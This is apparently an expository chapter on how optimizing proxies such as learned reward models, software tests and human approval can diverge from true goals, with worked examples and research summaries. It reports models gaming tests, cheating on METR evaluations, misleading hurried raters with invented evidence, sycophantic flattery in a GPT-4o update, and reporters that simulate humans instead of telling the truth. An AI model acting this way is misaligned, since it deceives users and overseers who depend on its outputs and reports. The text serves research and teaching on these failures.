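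If the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the site starts with 1 unit of each and 7 of each other feature, for a true value of 16. As the program shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the true value rises to 20, when all four features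 equal 5, then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1, so a designer who watches only the proxy will see steady progress.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage can exceed any limit under two conditions. First, for any given level of value, going far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either infeasible or below that level. (Mathematically, the set of feasible states above that level is compact.) Second, at least one feature missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

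### An example with two features

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines these conditions with a smaller example. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. One way to maximize the proxy is to spend the unused resources on x first, then take resources from y:

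| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Resources used | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

The true value first rises almost to its maximum of 6.64 (at x = y = 3.32), then falls well below its starting point. The trade-off is worst in the last steps, where giving up the final unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness.

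If the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, maximizing the proxy leads to the same final state, but the true value rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth's first objection to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second result is based on this case. It meets their condition on feasible states, yet maximizing the proxy leaves people better off because beauty can't fall below zero. Their theorem guarantees harm only when a missing feature can fall far enough, and in practice it may not be able to.

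Neth also objects that the condition excludes any true value with a lower limit. Suppose the true value is 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)) instead of x + y, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The states are still ranked in the same order, and maximizing x still leads to the same bad corner, but the condition no longer holds. A proxy can therefore fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest possible true value has at least one missing feature above its minimum. In that case, maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best state. Actual Balance holds if some missing feature is above its minimum in the current state, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. In that case, maximizing the proxy eventually leads to a state worse than the current one. The example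 satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point. It satisfies Actual Balance from (3, 3), because no state without beauty has a true value above 4.25, but not from (2, 2).

Minimal Balance can also fail, in which case the proxy may be harmless. Neth gives a case in which the true value is x + 2y, the resources limit x + y to 5, and the proxy is y. The machine spends everything on y, which is also the best use of the resources.

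In the first example, maximizing the proxy yields 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.4 units less than maximizing the true value. Measuring beauty would let a designer maximize the true value, so it is worth up to 2.4 units.

These results concern final states, so they don't show how soon the true value will start to fall, and a program that stops early may do only good. They also don't show that a typical proxy is disastrous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that if proxies are allowed to differ from human values even slightly, at least one of the allowed proxies is catastrophic. But the proof constructs an artificial proxy, and the paper expects most natural proxies to be well aligned if they have to match human values closely. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how quickly a real proxy fails.

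### Reward models and the distance from the starting point

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models often learn one from people's choices. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r, to predict these choices. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

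1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater will choose either one is 50%. If one answer leads by 1 point, its chance of being chosen is 73%, and if it leads by 2 points, its chance is 88%. The training label is the rater's choice, and the score is a proxy for the quality of the answer.

Developers can optimize against this score in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes many answers and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model the policy in this context because it assigns a probability to each possible answer.

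To measure how far optimization has moved a policy, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the initial probability of answer y and π(y) the probability after optimization, then

KL = sum over all answers of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

with natural logarithms. Suppose a policy at first gives a short answer half of the time and a long one the other half. If training raises the share of long answers to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the policy always gives the long answer, it is 0.69, and if nothing changes, it is 0. For best-of-n sampling, researchers use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

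The divergence measures how much a policy's behavior has changed, not whether the change is good.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of answers changes as a model is optimized against a learned reward. They used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), whose scores they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy (the model that writes the answers) against each proxy and measured the gold reward of its answers.

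The gold reward first rose and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold reward well:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how much overoptimization worsens them. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls back to its starting value of 0 when d is 5.

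Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score a very long answer highly even though the added length no longer helps. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Noise in the proxy can't explain the fall alone. If the noise is independent of the true reward and normally distributed, it only reduces the gain from choosing high scores, as it did for the drug candidates.

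Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimization, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. A larger policy gained less from optimization, probably because it started from better answers, but it did not overoptimize more. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger ones. Their models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

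Overoptimization also occurs in some newer methods that train the policy directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

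### How much a set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from optimization:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain is the increase in average true reward over the initial policy. σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers. K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When p is smaller, a comparison made for one prompt helps less with another. min{…} means the smaller of its two terms, so either the allowed divergence or the data can set the limit.

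Both terms arise because exceptional answers are hard to find. A policy with a divergence budget of K can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K answers. The data impose a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In this model the developer knows nothing about the rest, so the best possible policy picks the best of those 2pM. The highest of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws, as it did for the drug candidates.

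If σ and p are both 1 and the developer allows a large divergence, the gain from a thousand comparisons is at most √(2 × log 2,001) = 3.9. With a million comparisons, the limit is 5.4, which is only 38% higher for a thousand times as much data. The developer would also have to let K rise from 7.6 to 14.5 to get that increase. If K stayed at 2, the limit would be 2 in both cases.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM). With a smaller K, the developer wastes some of the data. With a larger one, the policy may overoptimize, though the formula doesn't show that moving further does harm, only that it can't raise the limit. They also prove that with large budgets and well-chosen comparisons, a developer can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit.

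The derivation assumes that the true rewards follow a bell curve and that each answer's reward is independent of every other's. Under the second assumption, comparing two answers gives no information about a third, even a similar one. But developers train reward models to score answers nobody has compared, so the figures of 3.9 and 5.4 aren't forecasts for a real system.

Aouad and colleagues therefore tested whether the shape of the curve holds in practice. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the "true" reward and labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts with it. They then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labeled pairs. To test the proxies, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to pick the best of n answers, and recorded the highest average true reward its picks reached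 at any n.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. For all the proxies trained on noiseless labels, the √(log M) curve explained between 97% and 99%. Adding realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, lowered this to about 95–96%. Some other slowly growing curves fit nearly as well. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well as √(log M), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The data therefore strongly support diminishing returns but only partly support the √(log M) formula.

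In both this experiment and that of Gao and colleagues, a model produces the "true" reward. This makes thousands of measurements practical, but the results don't account for any difference between that model and people, or for errors in the human judgments themselves. The researchers also used the true reward to find the best n for each proxy, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do.

### Programs that pass the tests

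For programming and mathematics, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check. A program earns a reward if it passes a set of software tests, and a mathematical answer earns one if it matches the known solution. These checks cover only part of what users want, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), notes that people often expect them to be hard to exploit because they are objective. Suppose users want a program that sorts any list, and the tests use only three lists. A program that stores the three correct results passes, and so does one that sorts properly. Both earn the same reward, so training does not favor the program that sorts properly.

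Wang and colleagues use the term reward hacking for behavior that raises the proxy while defeating its purpose. For example, a policy may write longer or more flattering answers, make up reasoning to go with a guessed result, exploit known biases of the model that scores it, or change the tests. The researchers hypothesize that all of these happen because developers compress many human aims into one score, so some kinds of bad behavior score as well as good behavior. The sorting example shows how this works in a simple case.

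Cheating now makes it hard to measure what the strongest models can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours or at more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR considered neither figure robust, and they differ by a factor of more than 20, so a reader who sees only one learns very little about what the model can do.

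Tests can also reject correct programs, as OpenAI has found in its audits of coding benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, asks models to fix real software problems. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit covered only problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark may be lower, but the flawed problems it found alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can make their scores too high. A developer who trains a model on faulty tests like these teaches it to guess what the tests expect, even when that differs from what the user asked for.

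### Stopping early and staying close

Since the true value often rises before it falls, a developer can try to stop near the peak. In Neth's example from (3, 3), stopping as soon as the unused resources run out gives 6.58, only 0.06 short of the best possible result. Neth regards this as a plausible remedy because the developer needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much. Even that can be difficult to tell, because harm may appear late or the true value may fall for a reason unrelated to the proxy. If the true value falls from the first step, stopping can only limit the loss.

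Many developers also penalize moving away from the initial policy by maximizing the average reward minus a constant times the KL divergence. If the constant is 0.1, increasing the divergence from 5 to 10 is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.5. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping early. It made the policy settle sooner, but at any given divergence the proxy reward was higher than without the penalty and the gold reward was no better. They cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

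A limit on divergence also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A policy can change its style a lot without harm, while a small, well-aimed change can do a lot of damage. The effect of a given limit also depends on the method, since reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose restricting the optimization more precisely, by holding every feature missing from the proxy at its current level. Any increase in the proxy would then be a real gain. In Neth's example, beauty would stay at 3 and happiness would rise to 3.58. They acknowledge that this is hard to do, because there are probably many missing features and the designer may not know what they are. A KL penalty is easier to apply because it doesn't require a list of the missing features, but without that list it can't protect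 any particular one.

### Changing the proxy and combining several

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose changing the proxy as the world changes. At x = 4 and y = 2 in Neth's example, a small increase in happiness takes four times the resources of the same increase in beauty, because the resources needed are proportional to 2ˣ = 16 for happiness and 2ʸ = 4 for beauty. A designer who notices this can tell the machine to pursue beauty for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some further assumptions about value and resource use, repeatedly trading the least valuable feature per unit of resources for the most valuable one, with all the others held fixed, leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that a designer who could measure every feature and its effect on the true value, as this method requires, would have little need for a proxy.

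Language model developers can use a weaker version, in which they collect fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. These comparisons cover the kinds of answers that optimization has begun to produce, where the old reward model was least reliable. Gao and colleagues estimate that with reinforcement learning, dividing the same total distance d among k rounds would add β × d × log k to the final gold reward, or about 1.4 × β × d for four rounds. They calculated this from their formula and did not test it experimentally. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

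Using several reward models at once can catch errors that they don't share. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 9, 3 and 2, and another answer 6, 6 and 5. A developer using only the first model would choose the first answer. A developer who ranks answers by their lowest score would choose the second, because its lowest score is 5 rather than 2. But if all three models learned from raters who favored long answers, they may all give an overlong answer a 9. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which combining reward models reduced overoptimization, though one of these, by Eisenstein and colleagues, concluded that combining them does not eliminate the problem. Neth points out more generally that even a large set of proxies can miss a feature that nobody can measure.

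### Measures kept out of training

All of these remedies work better if the developer has other evidence about the end goal. The developer can keep a measure out of training, such as a set of human judgments or extra software tests, and use it only to check the results. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out measure falls, the developer should stop training. The held-out measure can be slow and expensive because the developer needs it only for occasional checks, not for every answer the policy produces.

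However, training on a good measure might produce a better model than keeping it out of training. Suppose half of a developer's training runs produce a good model. All the good models pass a held-out test, and so do 10% of the bad ones. Then 55% of the models pass, and 91% of those are good (50 out of 55). If the developer trains on the test instead, every model may pass. If 70% of the models are now good, a model that passes is less likely to be good than before. If 95% are good, training on the test was the better choice, although the developer can no longer use the test to identify the remaining 5%.

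Every model passes the test in both cases, so the results don't distinguish them. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs another measure that training has not used. It must not closely resemble the test, because a model that has learned to satisfy one will probably satisfy the other.

Developers can also make a held-out measure less reliable without training on it, as happened with the cancer drug predictions. If they try a hundred versions of a model and release the one with the best held-out score, they have run a best-of-100 search against that measure and need a different held-out measure for the final check.

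## When human judgment is the only label

Human judgments are a useful check on a model only if the judges can tell good answers from bad ones. A chemist can check a predicted protein shape by measuring the protein, but no instrument measures whether an explanation is true or advice is useful. For goals like these, the label is something a person wrote or approved, and often the only way to check it is to ask more people.

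### Text as a label

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the model learns to predict the next word of a text. The label is the word the writer used, so the probability the model gives each word approaches the share of writers who would use it at that point. Getting these shares right takes a lot of knowledge about the world. For example, doing the arithmetic helps the model predict the end of a worked arithmetic problem.

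A language model is trained to predict what people write, which differs from the truth wherever writers are mistaken, joking, selling something or telling a story. Suppose 70% of the texts that mention a popular health belief repeat it and 30% correct it. A model with unlimited data will give the belief a probability of 70%, even if every expert rejects it. The same model may correct the belief in a passage that opens like a medical textbook, because such passages are more likely to contain the correction.

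People also don't write everything down, and they seldom write that they don't know something. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that these gaps lead models to make false statements even if every statement in the training text is true. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

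Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only the ones its training text mentions. To estimate how often a new statement will concern someone the text never covered, statisticians use the share of statements that appear exactly once. If that share is 20%, about 20% of further birthday statements will concern people the model has no record of. A model that fits the text closely will complete those statements with a date anyway, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. For birthdays, Kalai and colleagues' theorem says that, with at least 99% probability,

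error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of statements that appear once, N is the number of statements, and δ measures how far the model's overall confidence differs from the frequencies in the text. With s at 20%, a billion statements and δ near zero, the model gets at least 19% wrong. With ten thousand statements, the third term is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by two of the same researchers, had a simpler version of the theorem that didn't allow for the answer "I don't know".

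A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would predict text very badly. So the result applies to models trained only to fit text, and later training can change their behavior. Some errors have other causes. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. A better model can fix that kind of mistake, but it still can't recall facts that nobody recorded, such as someone's birthday.

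### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this, because it gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model knows the answers to 70 and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it says "I don't know" to those 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, on average it scores 76 and makes 24 false statements. A developer who picks the model with the highest score will pick the one that guesses.

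Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank such an answer below one with a factual error. They propose adding a confidence target to the instructions of existing tests. With a target of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 9. A model that is right with probability p then gains from answering only if

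p − 9 × (1 − p) > 0,

which means p must be above 90%. In the example, the model that admits ignorance still scores 70, while the one that guesses scores 76 − 9 × 24 = −140.

Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which could adopt this scoring itself. They support their explanation with a proof and a count of benchmarks, but not with an experiment that trains models under both kinds of scoring. The proof shows that guessing never lowers the expected score on the usual tests, but not how much of the false output this incentive causes. The remedy also requires questions with known answers. For other questions, a person has to judge whether the answer is right.

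### Copying a rater's mistakes

Suppose a rater labels 1,000 answers as true or false and gets 50 of them wrong. A model that predicts the rater's verdicts can match all 1,000 labels, while one that reports the truth matches only 950. Training adjusts a model to match its labels, so it pushes the model toward copying the rater. More labels from the same rater increase the advantage of copying, since at the same error rate the truthful model misses 5,000 labels out of 100,000. The copying model will also score higher on a test that uses held-back labels from that rater.

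This assumes that the mistakes are predictable. If the rater pressed the wrong button 50 times at random, no model could predict which labels were wrong, and the best it could do is predict the true label with 95% confidence. Random slips are easy to reduce. If three raters each make such slips independently on 5% of labels, their majority verdict is wrong only about 7 times in 1,000. But if all three trust a confident tone or share a false belief, the majority will be wrong in the same 50 cases as before.

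A developer might try to model how raters reach their verdicts, treating the truth as a hidden quantity behind them. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt explains why this can fail even when the model predicts the verdicts well. In his example, a model infers what drinks people like from what they buy, but the data don't include the temperature. Suppose more tourists visit the shop on warm days, when everyone buys cold drinks. The model may then infer that tourists prefer cold drinks. It will predict summer sales well but mispredict what tourists buy in winter.

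Suppose raters approve 70% of false answers written in a confident tone and 60% of true answers written hesitantly. If a developer assumes that verdicts depend only on truth and random error, the model will rate the confident false answers as more likely to be true than the hesitant true ones. Its predictions of approval will be correct, but the hidden variable the developer calls "truth" will partly measure tone.

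Steinhardt suggests accepting a hidden quantity only if it leads to good predictions in many situations, including ones unlike the training data. He admits it is unclear how to train for this, because developers usually have no data from those other situations. A reader commenting on his essay objects that a capable enough system would keep trying different kinds of model until one fit. That would help if the developer's only mistake were choosing the wrong kind of model, but a model could fit the human verdicts perfectly without showing which of them are wrong.

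### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the hardest version of the problem, in which an AI system has information that its raters lack. In its example, a vault holds a diamond. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search program picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent what happened to the diamond. The researchers want to train a second model, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

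"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and reports what it indicates. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator matches the labels better. If they label only easy cases and make no mistakes, both reporters match the labels equally well, as the formulas for dose and time did, and the labels don't determine which one the developer gets.

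The paper proposes a series of remedies and looks for a case in which each would fail:

| Proposal | Why it might favor the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person secretly tampers with the vault and labels the result | This person knows about tricks that an observer would miss | A simulator of a very thorough observer would find every trick a person could think of |
| AI assistants teach people new science before they label cases | People can then recognize cleverer tampering | Training may give the predictor knowledge faster than assistants can explain it |
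| People adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best | They would then know what the predictor knows | That picture may contain nothing they recognize as a diamond |
| Penalize complicated reporters | Simulating a person takes a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complicated still |
| Penalize slow reporters | The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person well enough for the training questions may be quick |
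| Penalize answers that are inconsistent across similar cases | The human simulator reports only tampering that people can see | A reporter may learn to pass every consistency check that people can apply |

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers another penalty, which favors reporters whose answers vary more. The human simulator could avoid this penalty by picking at random among the situations a person would consider possible.

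Christiano and colleagues reject any proposal once they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that works however capable AI becomes. The table therefore doesn't show that these methods would fail in practice. The researchers were most hopeful about penalizing slow reporters, since well-chosen training questions might make simulating a person slow enough for the penalty to work. Christiano gave a perhaps 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. The researchers also admit that they have no formal definition of what a model "knows", so their argument relies on examples in which the answer seems obvious.

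### Raters who became less accurate

In the vault, a search program finds actions that fool people. Something similar can happen when developers train a language model on people's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training of this kind makes wrong answers harder to detect (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They used two models with 7 billion parameters each, which are small and old by current standards.

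One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it against a reward model based on human judgments, then repeated the experiment with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot answers. The other model wrote programs and received a reward when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs similarly, using 2.4 simple tests on average.

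The researchers then asked 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them whether an output came from before or after training. The researchers already knew the right answers, so they could count the judges' mistakes. The last column of the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
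|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The first group of judges, who chose between two options, ended up less accurate than chance. After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programs were harder to read and more often passed the judges' own tests while failing other tests.

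The time limits probably contributed to the high error rates. Judges had three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. But the limits were the same before and after training, so they don't explain the increase in errors. The limits also make the experiment more informative about hurried raters than careful ones.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

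In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

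Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the favorable user results. Those results were weak confirmation because the A/B test, like the thumbs-up ratings, measured whether people liked an answer at the time. The testers' doubts were more independent evidence, but they were vague and unquantified.

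OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes. It promised to include sycophancy in its release tests and to let doubts about a model's behavior block a release even when the numbers look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised changes to training and to the standing instructions the model receives.

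### Models that back down

Sycophancy still appears to be a problem. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models respond when users ask them to reconsider an answer. It suggests that models treat the request as evidence of a mistake because such requests usually followed poor answers in training. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers couldn't inspect the models' internals to confirm it.

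A model that backs down too easily can make human oversight useless or harmful. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer challenges all 10 wrong answers but also 15 right ones. If the model always changes a challenged answer, it ends up with 85 right, five fewer than without the review. The paper points out that an outside observer can't tell whether a model has corrected a mistake or given in.

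*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also connects sycophancy to training on human preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper on how training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. These findings are about agreement with users, which differs from what Wen and colleagues measured, because a flattering answer may be accurate and a faulty program can fool a reviewer without flattering anyone.

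### Is the truth easier to learn?

Some researchers are more optimistic because they think the truth may be the simpler pattern. In the example of the 1,000 answers, a model that copies the rater has to learn the truth in most cases and also everything that fools the rater. If the 50 mistakes have 50 unrelated causes, the training data contain only one example of each, which is too few to learn from. The truthful model would then predict new verdicts best. With 100,000 labels, each cause would appear about 100 times and the model could learn to copy it. On this view, a small set of careful labels may be safer than a huge set with the same error rate.

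Christiano and colleagues take this argument seriously. They estimate that if 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, developers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But they point out that a predictor may already contain a good model of human behavior, which the human simulator could reuse. A language model is especially likely to contain one, because it is pretrained to predict what people write.

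Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that models' internal activity contains information about whether their answers are accurate. They also reproduce an OpenAI chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but after reinforcement learning it matched less closely. Pretraining can therefore produce usable information about what is likely to be true, but later training can make a model's stated confidence less reliable.

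Wen and colleagues had less success reading such information from a model. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. In earlier work, this method had almost perfectly detected a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs (an AUROC of 0.993). It did no better than chance on the misleading outputs that resulted from ordinary training. This was one method on small models, but it shows that a detector's success on planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise in ordinary training.

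### Helping the raters

Raters can do better with more time and help. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But the first reward model in the table was also trained on labels from people who had no time limit, and training against it still raised by 24 percentage points the share of wrong answers that hurried judges approved.

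Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a rater might be wrong, and keeping only the verdicts the rater is still confident in. Suppose the critic's warnings lead the rater to withdraw 200 of the 1,000 verdicts, including 48 of the 50 wrong ones. A model that copies the rater now matches all 800 remaining labels, and a truthful model matches 798. Training still favors copying, but a modest penalty on complicated or slow models might reverse that.

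The critic has to be reliable too. If developers reward it for warnings that raters find convincing, it may learn to raise persuasive doubts about correct verdicts. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the assistants are honest, because they think the hardest difficulties remain even then.

### Answers that a proof or test can check

Persuasive writing doesn't affect automatic checks of programs and mathematical answers. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the user asked, but that is usually much easier than checking a long proof. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues' experiment came with 34 tests on average, and many of the faulty programs that fooled the judges would have failed the full set.

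Suppose a developer can check only 500 of the 1,000 answers and corrects the 25 rater mistakes among them. A truthful model then matches 975 labels, because it disagrees with the rater's 25 remaining mistakes. A model that always copies the rater also matches 975. But a model that reports the truth on the checked answers and copies the rater on the rest matches all 1,000.

The developer can discard the 500 unchecked labels. The truthful model then matches all 500 checked ones and the model that always copies the rater matches 475, so training favors the truthful model. But the model that is truthful only where checks exist also matches all 500. To distinguish it from the fully truthful model, the developer needs questions whose answers could not be checked during training but become known later.

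## Checking against real outcomes

Real outcomes often arrive late or cost a lot to measure, so a developer may have thousands of predictions but know what happened in only a few hundred cases. An estimate from those cases alone is imprecise, and an estimate from the predictions alone may be biased. Combining the two can give an estimate that is more precise than the known cases allow and free of the model's bias.

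### Correcting an average with a few checked cases

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain how to combine the two. To estimate an average, a researcher takes the average of the predictions and subtracts the model's average error on the checked cases:

estimate = average prediction − average of (prediction − truth) on the checked cases.

Suppose a health service wants to know how common an illness is. Across 10,000 patients, a model's predicted chance of having it averages 30%. Doctors then thoroughly examine another 200 patients, chosen at random from the same population. The model's predictions for these 200 average 31%, but 25% of them have the illness. The predictions are therefore about 6 percentage points too high on average, and the corrected estimate is 30% − 6% = 24%.

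The 95% confidence interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √(s²/n + v²/N),

where s is the standard deviation of the errors on the n checked cases and v is the standard deviation of the N predictions. If s is 0.4, the margin is about 0.055, so the true share probably lies between 0.185 and 0.295. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 examinations. A researcher who trusted the 10,000 predictions alone would report 0.30 with a margin of less than 0.01, which looks much more precise but is probably wrong.

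The predictions help more when they are more accurate. The 200 examinations alone would give an estimate of 0.25 with a margin of 0.060, so the model in this example adds little. If its errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin would fall to about 0.028. Reaching that margin without the model would take roughly 900 examinations.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on six real problems. In one, biologists wanted to know whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in regions that have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold's predictions helped identify those regions. Treating the predictions as measurements greatly overstated the association. Showing that the association exists took 799 measured positions without the predictions and 316 with them. In another, predictions from satellite images reduced the number of plots that had to be checked to estimate deforestation in the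 Amazon from 35 to 21. Across the six problems, the method reduced the number of measurements needed by about 15% to 60%. Treating predictions as measurements gave an interval that missed the true value in all six.

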